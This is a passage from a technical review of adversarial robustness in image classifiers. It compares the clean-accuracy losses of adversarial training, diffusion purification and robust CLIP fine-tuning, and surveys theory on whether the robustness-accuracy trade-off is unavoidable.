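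The gap in clean accuracy between robust networks and the best ordinary models has narrowed over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 60.25% for those from 2020 to 77.35% for those from 2024, although part of the rise comes from better architectures. The ten most robust networks on each l-infinity leaderboard also have above-average clean accuracy: 93.65% on CIFAR-10, 74.87% on CIFAR-100 and 77.94% on ImageNet. But only two of the 184 matched networks have higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

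### The same classifier with different defenses

*VanillaBench* covers adversarial training but not denoisers or super-resolution. A fair comparison of all these defenses must use the same classifier, images, attack and perturbation budget. The most complete set of matched results comes from Nie et al. and Park et al., for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Points lost | AutoAttack | DiffAttack |
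|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 64.02% | 12.11 | 37.89% | no matched figure |
| Denoising without diffusion | no matched figure | | no matched figure | |
| Diffusion purification (DiffPure) | 67.79% | 8.34 | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| Super-resolution alone | 73.68% | 2.45 | no matched figure | |
| Super-resolution and diffusion (PuriFlow) | 71.68% | 4.45 | 52.92% | 43.75% |

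Park and colleagues don't report a DiffAttack score for the adversarially trained network. Super-resolution by itself loses the least clean accuracy, but they tested it only against a grey-box attacker.

The missing row for denoising reflects a gap in the evidence. The denoisers of Liao and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues protected other networks under other perturbation budgets. Park and colleagues tested three traditional denoisers with ResNet-50, but only as a first step before diffusion. The choice of first step can change clean accuracy by 15 points. With a diffusion length of 0.09, clean accuracy was 72.97% after super-resolution, 71.15% after wavelet denoising, 64.32% after non-local means and 57.80% after total variance minimization.

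The table also leaves out the blur and super-resolution defense of Dai and colleagues. The defense lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, but their attacker could not compute gradients through the blur. They also label their comparison with adversarial training as AutoAttack at 8/255, yet the robust accuracies they list for four adversarially trained networks are identical to those Nie and colleagues reported at 4/255.

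The clean accuracies in the table are more precise than the robust ones. Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran AutoAttack on 512 images, so the robust accuracies have a standard error of about two points. Dai and colleagues list 34.96% for the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255, which is lower than its 37.89% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. DiffPure's three-point lead over adversarial training under AutoAttack is therefore too small to show which is more robust, and adversarial training leads under DiffAttack.

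Purification also lowers clean accuracy less than adversarial training does with other classifiers. DeiT-S, a small transformer, scores 79.90% on ImageNet without a defense, 66.50% after adversarial training, 73.63% with DiffPure and 75.69% with PuriFlow. On CIFAR-10, a 70-layer wide ResNet scores 95.79% without a defense and 95.31% with a newer diffusion purifier combined with super-resolution. An adversarially trained network of the same design scores only 92.22%, but it is more accurate under PGD with EOT at 8/255, scoring 69.97% compared with 64.86% for the purifier.

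A longer diffusion length lowers a purifier's clean accuracy, but the size of the drop varies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports results for DiffPure with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, under PGD at 4/255. Raising the diffusion length from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy by about a point, from 73.96% to 72.85%, and raised robust accuracy from 40.63% to 48.24%. At 0.4 both fell, to 61.71% and 41.67%. Kang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 65.62% at 0.2, so the figures depend on the setup.

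Holding the classifier fixed is the right way to measure how much a defense lowers clean accuracy, but a user can choose a better classifier. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L that Reznik and colleagues tested on 1,000 ImageNet images had 78.8% clean accuracy and 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Each figure is higher than any corresponding figure in the table, including the clean accuracy of the undefended ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-L has 197.8 million weights, about eight times as many as ResNet-50.

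### How common attacks must be for a defense to pay

A defense loses accuracy on ordinary images and gains it on attacked ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how common attacks are. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, C₀ the clean accuracy without the defense, C the clean accuracy with it, and R the robust accuracy with it. If the undefended classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the defended one is right more often when

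(1 − p) · C + p · R > (1 − p) · C₀

which rearranges to

p > (C₀ − C) / (C₀ − C + R)

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses 12.11 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 37.89 on adversarial ones, so it classifies more images correctly than the undefended network only when more than about 24% of them are adversarial (12.11 / (12.11 + 37.89)). If 1,000 of 10,000 images are adversarial, the undefended network gets about 6,850 right, all of them clean, and the defended one gets about 6,140 right (5,760 clean and 380 adversarial). If 3,000 are adversarial, the defended network gets about 5,620 right and the undefended one about 5,330.

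DiffPure beats no defense once more than about 17% of inputs are adversarial under AutoAttack, or 23% under DiffAttack. For PuriFlow, the thresholds are 8% and 9%. Under DiffAttack, the stronger attack, DiffPure beats adversarial training only while fewer than about 28% of inputs are adversarial, because above that point its lower robust accuracy outweighs its higher clean accuracy. It therefore beats both alternatives only when about 23% to 28% of inputs are adversarial, and the robust accuracies are uncertain enough that this range may not exist.

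The calculation assumes that attackers are as capable as the benchmark attack, but they may be weaker. Against Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image at 4/255, an undefended ResNet-50 keeps 9.25% accuracy on ImageNet and DiffPure keeps 62.88%. The defense therefore gains 53.63 points of accuracy on attacked images instead of 40.93, and the threshold falls from 17% to 13%. The calculation also treats attacked images as a random sample and the rate of attack as fixed. Real attackers choose their images, and some may give up when they meet a defense.

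The most doubtful assumption is that all errors are equally bad. If an error on an attacked image does k times as much damage as one on an ordinary image, the threshold for adversarial training becomes

p > 12.11 / (12.11 + 37.89 · k)

If an error on an adversarial input is 10 times as harmful as an error on a clean one (k = 10), adversarial training is worthwhile when more than 3% of inputs are adversarial. At k = 100, this threshold drops to 0.3%. If only one input in a thousand is adversarial, k must be above about 320. A large k is reasonable for an automatic door that recognizes employees, because failing to recognize one causes a short delay, while admitting an intruder may cause a serious loss.

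High stakes do not always justify the defense. For a car, misreading an ordinary stop sign may be as dangerous as misreading a tampered one. If so, k is close to 1, and a defended network with these accuracies would make the car less safe unless at least about a quarter of the signs were adversarial.

### Some classes lose far more than others

An average can hide large losses in particular classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, once normally and once on PGD examples at 8/255. Every class has the same number of training images. These are the two hardest and two easiest classes for the ordinary network:

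| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under PGD at 8/255, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats and by only 2.9 for ships. Cats also gain the least robustness. A user who saw only the average clean accuracy of 84.5% would not expect the network to miss a third of the cats. The loss is more even in relative terms, since the error rate roughly triples for both cats and cars. But cats started with six times as many errors as cars, so tripling the rate adds far more errors for cats.

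Xu and colleagues found similar gaps when they used a wide ResNet, l2 adversarial training, randomized smoothing or SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) independently describes the same widening on CIFAR-10. According to *GF-Score* (2026), that study showed robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 points between classes.

The widening could simply be a by-product of lower average accuracy. To test this, Xu and colleagues analyzed an artificial problem with two classes, one compact and one spread out. In a one-dimensional version, the compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The single threshold with the fewest errors, −0.34, misclassifies 5% of the compact class and 12% of the spread-out class.

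If an attacker can move every point by up to 1 toward the other class, adversarial training is like ordinary training with the centers at −1 and 1. The best threshold moves to 0.24, because so much of the compact class now lies near the boundary that protecting it prevents the most errors. On clean data, the new threshold misclassifies 1% of the compact class and 19% of the spread-out class. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 10%, but the difference between the two classes' error rates more than doubles.

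Adversarial training can widen the gap between classes even when it barely changes the average. The model doesn't fully match the CIFAR-10 experiment, because its easy class gains accuracy, whereas cars and ships both lost accuracy in the experiment. The pattern still lacks a complete explanation. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that the robust accuracies of different classes tend to form two separate clusters, and leaves the cause to future research.

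The effect is milder on ImageNet. Amerehi and Healy adversarially trained a ResNet-50 for ten passes through the data at a budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255. Clean error rose from 20.87% to 32.17% on average, and its standard deviation across the 1,000 classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 points. Error under 40-step PGD fell from 94.06% to 70.32%.

They also tested both networks with ReaL, a corrected set of ImageNet labels that allows several right answers for one image. The average accuracy loss was then 9.6 points instead of 11.3, so faulty labels explain only a small part of it. The average error also rose on images with ordinary faults such as blur, noise and fog, from 58.06% to 71.41%.

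### Vision-language models

Adversarial training can also make a model worse at tasks it never trained on. OpenAI's CLIP learned from more than 400 million captioned images, and it represents images and text in the same space. It classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training images from the dataset it is classifying.

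The usual way to make CLIP robust is adversarial fine-tuning, a short round of adversarial training that updates its image encoder. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same CLIP model, ViT-B/32, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 during training. Each method's scores are averaged over 14 datasets, including pet, food, car, aircraft and satellite images.

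| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 0.07% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| AdvFLYP with regularization | 55.84% | 37.74% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |

TeCoA, the standard method, trains CLIP to match attacked ImageNet pictures with their class names, and lowers clean accuracy by 10.7 points. FARE uses no labels and trains CLIP only to keep its representation of a picture stable under attack. It lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points but adds much less robustness. AdvFLYP, by Xing and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP on a million captioned web images. It lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points and is the most robust of the six methods under AutoAttack.

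TGA-ZSR loses almost nine points of clean accuracy and provides almost no robustness in return. It averaged 37.93% under ten-step PGD, which made it look like one of the best methods, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Such a drop suggests gradient masking.

By the break-even formula, TeCoA raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 25% of inputs. The threshold is about 14% for AdvFLYP and 11% for FARE. TeCoA's threshold is about the same as that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but TeCoA protects against perturbations only a quarter as large. When Xing and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 4/255, none of the four methods they tested averaged more than 4.15% accuracy under AutoAttack.

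The loss is largest on some of the tasks that least resemble ImageNet classification. TeCoA lowered clean accuracy from 96.41% to 91.48% on STL10, a set of common animals and vehicles, but from 83.83% to 55.79% on Food101, where the task is to name dishes. Testing PMG-AFT only on ImageNet would miss the loss. This defense, which adds a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's outputs, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.75% to 61.74% but lowered it from 33.28% to 21.47% on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places.

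On satellite images, a defense can lose more accuracy on clean pictures than it gains under attack. The EuroSAT task is to sort satellite pictures into ten types of land use, so guessing would score about 10%. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) gives results for CLIP after fine-tuning at 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. TeCoA lowered clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 42.55% to 16.36%, and raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 from 0.03% to 11.95%. FARE did slightly better on clean images, at 21.10%, and slightly worse under attack, at 10.71%. With TeCoA's figures, the defended model would be right more often than the undefended one only if attackers altered more than two thirds of the pictures. Xing and colleagues, who fine-tuned on the full ImageNet, measured a smaller drop in clean accuracy for TeCoA, from 38.32% to 26.97%, but even then attackers would have to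 alter close to half of the pictures.

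## Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable?

Almost every adversarially trained network is less accurate on ordinary images than its ordinarily trained counterpart. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) still calls this trade-off persistent. The loss is unavoidable only if no classifier can be both robust and as accurate as an ordinary one. But such a classifier may exist, and current training may fail to find it.

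### A problem where robustness must lower accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable, using an artificial problem. The problem has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

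With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right class 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise in any one weak feature. Shifting all the weak features toward the wrong class moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

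No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

against an l-infinity budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves.

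The factor of 19 comes from cases where the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. They disagree on about 50 of every 1,000 clean examples, and the weak features are almost always right. After the attack they disagree on about 950, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, because the attacker has given the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. If it follows the strong feature in a tenth of these disagreements, it gets about five more clean examples wrong and 95 more attacked ones right.

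The theorem holds for any training method, network size and amount of data, but it requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and a budget large enough to reverse the weak features. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the weak features would still average 0.02 under attack, and the classifier that averages them would have 97.7% robust accuracy and 99.9% clean accuracy.

### Fragile features in real photographs

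The argument applies to photographs only if they too contain features that are useful but easy to reverse. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of this in MNIST, using linear classifiers. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

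The strongest evidence from photographs comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature non-robust if it helps predict the class of ordinary images but stops helping, or even misleads, once an attacker has changed the image within the budget. To test whether such features matter, they perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with pictures of dogs labeled "cat". They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled images.

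| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet uses only some of ImageNet's classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class. The last row is the most convincing evidence, although its scores are the lowest. If the rule relabels every dog as a cat, a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. Learning visible features therefore lowers the score in this version, but the network still reached 43.7%.

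In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted it until it produced the same last-layer features in an adversarially trained network as the original did. Ordinary training on these rebuilt images produced a network with considerable robustness, so fragility depends partly on what the training images contain.

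These experiments show that ordinary networks use fragile features, but not that high accuracy requires them. In the artificial problem, the weak features correct the 5% of cases that the strong feature gets wrong. In photographs, the fragile features might only repeat what an animal's shape already shows, and a robust network could then ignore them without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful at all, given that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels.

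### How close the classes are

Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRADES, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues that reaches 73.71% robust accuracy has a natural error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 20.0%.

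The equation is true of every classifier, so it doesn't by itself imply a trade-off. Lowering natural error raises boundary error, or the reverse, only if the classes are too close together. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the class alternates in strips as wide as the budget. A classifier with a boundary at every change of class has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighboring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is lower, at 50%. If empty gaps of more than twice the budget separated the strips, a boundary in the middle of each gap would avoid both errors.

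In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether image datasets have such gaps by searching for the closest pairs of images with different labels, using the l-infinity distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
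| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, every distance is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every perturbation smaller than r. It assigns an input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves a cat picture by less than r leaves it within r of a cat and more than r from any image of another class. They concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

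The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that photographs meet its condition. The l-infinity distance depends only on the largest difference, so almost any two different photographs are far apart. A sample from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass this test, even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that problem. Two examples from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, and in a sample of 60,000 even the closest pair would differ by about 4, which is far more than twice the budget of 0.06.

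Yang and colleagues point out that the artificial problem doesn't meet their condition because its two classes overlap, but no sample of realistic size would reveal the overlap. They acknowledge that they measured particular datasets and not the full range of images behind them, and argue that close pairs must at least be rare. But close pairs are extremely rare in the artificial problem too, and it still has no classifier that is both accurate and robust.

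There is also some direct evidence that the classes are closer together than the table suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues' attack on their best network turned about 280 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into convincing pictures of something else within a budget of 8/255. Such pictures may rarely occur as real photographs. If they do, a classifier can't label both versions correctly and also resist the attack.

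### When training misses a good classifier

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. The classifier Yang and colleagues construct in their proof requires knowing every possible image of every class. A real network has to infer the classes from its training images, and adversarially trained networks are worse at this than ordinary ones.

Schmidt and colleagues had found a gap between training and test performance in robust accuracy, and Yang and colleagues found one in clean accuracy too. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images but only 83.5% on test images. An ordinary network's clean accuracy fell much less, from 100% to 93.8%.

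A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy fairly directly. It is less obvious why adversarial training should lower clean accuracy, since the extra examples are correctly labeled as long as the small changes don't alter what the image shows. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) used linear regression to show that even correctly labeled extra examples can increase error on clean data.

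In a simple case of their argument, the true rule adds the first of three input features to the third, so the correct weights are 1, 0 and 1. Suppose the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learning method picks the smallest, which are 0, 0 and 1. If we add the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are ½, ½ and 1. The added example moves the first weight closer to its correct value of 1 but moves the second away from its correct value of 0.

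Which change matters more depends on the test data. If the first two features vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second feature instead has a variance of 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. The labels contain no noise and the true rule fits every example, so the harm comes entirely from how the method sets the weights when the data don't determine them. The harm would disappear with enough examples to determine all three weights.

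If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training decreased as they added labeled images.

Tsipras and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. Both findings could be correct. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with more data, then shrinks, and finally vanishes. For perturbations large enough to change the correct answer, Min and colleagues proved that a trade-off remains even with unlimited data.

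The network may also be too simple. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example with n features, each of which equals the class, 1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 features, their sum favors the right class by 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 200, so a classifier that adds them up is almost always right. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse nearly every answer. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier resists this attack well. But rounding every feature to 1 or −1 before adding removes the perturbation, so a slightly more complex classifier is as accurate under attack as without it.

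Robustness can also require far more complexity than this. In Nakkiran's second example, one feature contains the answer but is faint enough for an attacker to erase. The other features also determine the answer, but computing it from them takes exponential time. A simple classifier can use the faint feature and always be right on clean data. A classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust exists, but it has to compute the answer from the other features, which takes too long to be practical.

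In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke also linked robustness to network size, proving under certain conditions that a network needs far more weights to fit its training data smoothly than just to fit it. Mądry and colleagues' wider networks gained both clean and robust accuracy. But because networks can already fit attacked training images well, size alone probably doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy. If a larger network helps, it would have to be by learning rules that also work on new images.

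### Two theorems from 2026

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. It compares the decision boundary that makes the fewest errors on clean data with the one that makes the fewest under attack. If the clean boundary is smooth, the distance between the two is at most a constant times the attack budget ε. If the clean boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε, so halving this bound requires reducing ε to a quarter of its size.

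Xu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of the smooth case, with one compact class and one spread-out class. The best threshold moves by about 0.05 with a budget of 0.1 and by about 0.10 with a budget of 0.2. Clean accuracy barely changes, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the best threshold. With a budget of 0.1, the clean error rises by only about 0.01 percentage points.

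The theorem has little bearing on the budgets used on photographs. For smooth boundaries, the constant typically grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. If it were exactly d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 would allow the boundary to move by up to 96, although a pixel value can't change by more than 1. The version for finite data also requires more than (1/ε)^(1.5·d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a number with more than 6,900 digits. The theorem also assumes that the data fill the whole space, whereas photographs probably occupy a tiny part of it.

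The other result proves that the loss can persist with unlimited data. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified transformers that read a set of labeled examples and then classify a new one without changing their weights. Each class follows a normal distribution. When the features are independent, the transformer learns to give feature i the weight

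μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where μᵢ is the feature's mean in the first class (−μᵢ in the second) and λᵢ is its variance. The number τ is zero in ordinary training and grows with the budget.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The second is more reliable, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero rather than one, but a much smaller change can reverse it. With an l2 budget of 0.5, τ is about 0.85.

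| Training | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | about 1% |
| Adversarial | 0.54 and 0.23 | 86.1% | 70.6% |

Kumano proved that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in this way whenever the budget is above zero and the informative features don't all have the same variance. If they do, τ shrinks every weight by the same factor and the answers don't change. The proof also assumes that the budget is too small to cancel the difference between the class means and that the transformer has enough layers. No classifier could be more robust on these data than the adversarially trained transformer, so a better architecture would not help.

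The two theorems are compatible, because a loss can exist at every budget and still shrink toward zero as the budget does. In the two-feature example, reducing the budget from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the loss of clean accuracy from almost 13 points to less than a tenth of a point. But normal distributions always overlap, so Kumano's result extends Tsipras and colleagues' argument to a wider family of artificial problems without showing that photographs belong to that family. Kumano also measured a loss of about ten points with ordinary transformers on two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet. This loss is consistent with the theorem, but finite data could have caused it.

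### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree first about whether photographs resemble the artificial problems. The answer depends on whether fragile features carry information about the class that robust features lack. One could test this directly by asking people to label clean images that an ordinary network gets right and an adversarially trained one gets wrong. People hardly notice changes of 8/255, so they presumably rely on robust features. If they label these images correctly, the necessary information is available to a robust classifier, and the loss on these images is avoidable in principle.

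If people failed too, this would support the suggestion by Tsipras and colleagues that networks may outperform humans on some benchmarks by using features that humans ignore. This evidence would not be conclusive, since a machine might find robust features that people miss.

Researchers could test for separation by using an image generator to search for pairs of realistic pictures that have different correct labels but are less than twice the perturbation budget apart. This would reveal far more than measuring the distances between images already in a dataset. Judges would have to confirm that both pictures could plausibly be real photographs, because a conflict between pictures that never occur doesn't lower accuracy on real ones.

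The other disagreement is about whether training can find a good classifier whenever one exists. To test this, researchers would need to compare networks with ordinary and adversarial training on the same growing set of images, then repeat the comparison with larger networks. If the gap in clean accuracy closes as data increase, finite data caused it, as Raghunathan and colleagues argue. If it closes only when the networks also grow, Nakkiran's explanation is more likely. If it levels off above zero no matter how much the data and networks grow, the result would favor Tsipras and colleagues' explanation.

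Results on CIFAR-10 suggest much of the loss is avoidable. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images has 93.68% clean accuracy, less than two points below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues list for an ordinary wide ResNet. However, the robust network is larger and had far more training images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on as many images, might score higher than 95.2%, so the actual loss could be more than two points.

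### Why purification loses accuracy

A purifier lowers clean accuracy for a different reason. It changes the image before it reaches the classifier, and this processing can't add information about that image's class and often removes some. This limits the accuracy of any classifier placed after the purifier, however it was trained.

Diffusion purification removes information when it adds noise. Suppose two equally likely pictures belong to different classes and differ only in 100 color values, each by 5% of the full range. Even an ideal classifier that knew both pictures in advance would confuse their noisy versions about 7% of the time at a diffusion length of 0.1, and about 24% of the time at 0.2. Most photographs of different classes differ much more, which helps explain why Kang and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell by only about three points between these two lengths.

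A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may lose some accuracy on purified ones simply because they look different, even when no information is missing. This is probably the main problem with super-resolution when the image stays enlarged, since the enlarged image should still contain nearly all the original information.

Researchers could separate the two causes by purifying a large training set, training a new classifier on it and testing that classifier on purified images. Any accuracy it recovers was lost only because the old classifier was unfamiliar with such images. The remaining gap would be an upper estimate of the loss from missing information, since the new classifier may not use all the information that remains. Purifying CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images one at a time would take about six days on a single GPU at the speed Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure.

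## Methods for reducing the loss

A method that raises robustness or clean accuracy without lowering the other shows that at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable, since an unavoidable loss would force every method to trade one for the other. If the method needed more images, the gain suggests that earlier training had too few, whereas a gain with the same images and computation means that earlier training used them inefficiently.

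### Exchanging one accuracy for the other

The weight β in TRADES controls the tradeoff between robust and clean accuracy. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, increasing β from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by about six points and lowered clean accuracy by about five. A larger training budget had a similar effect in Hou and Liu's networks.

Tuning β or the budget provides little evidence about whether the loss is necessary, since every network in the series comes from the same training method. But the results give a baseline for other methods, because a new method is an improvement only if it beats what an older one can reach by changing a single setting.

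### More images and better ones

Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds unlabeled images to adversarial training. An ordinary classifier first labels these images, and the robust classifier then trains on them along with the original labeled images. The ordinary classifier is more accurate on clean images, and the robust classifier gains some of that accuracy by training on its labels.

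Raghunathan and colleagues analyzed the method in linear regression, and their three-feature example from the previous section shows how it works. The correct weights were 1, 0 and 1, and ordinary training found 0, 0 and 1. Adding the training point (1, 1, 0) raised the error from 1 to 2.75 because it gave a weight of ½ to the second feature, which had a variance of 10.

Robust self-training must also fit both examples, so the third weight is 1 and the first two add up to 1. Among the weights that satisfy this, it picks those whose predictions on unlabeled data stay closest to the ordinary model's. That means minimizing

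w₁² + 10 · w₂²

which gives w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 1/11. The error falls to 0.09, far below that of ordinary training. The unlabeled data show that the second feature varies widely, so putting weight on it would change many predictions.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without label noise, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they found that robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but the experiment fits their view that limited data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy.

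Synthetic images serve the same purpose, and their quality matters as well as their number. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on two 70-layer wide ResNets for CIFAR-10. They report that both had trained on about 50 million images from diffusion models. The 2021 network had 88.74% clean and 66.18% robust accuracy, while the 2023 network, which used a better diffusion model, had 93.25% and 70.72%. The two training recipes also differed in other ways, so better images may not explain the whole gain of about 4.5 points on each measure.

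### Attacking borderline images less

Some methods try to reduce the loss in clean accuracy without adding training images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified borderline training images, which the network classified correctly but which an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could make it misclassify. Weakening or omitting the attack on these images during training hardly changed the robustness of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a suitable weak attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

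RAAT uses a smaller perturbation budget for borderline images. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, attacks both and blends the results. If the blend is half and half, the network is trained to give it the average of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. For example, if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.7 for the other, the target for the attacked blend is 0.8. This is meant to make the network's predictions change gradually as the image changes, instead of staying fixed and then jumping.

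The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Each score is an average over three training runs. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | RAAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 28-layer wide ResNet | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
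| CIFAR-100, 28-layer wide ResNet | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
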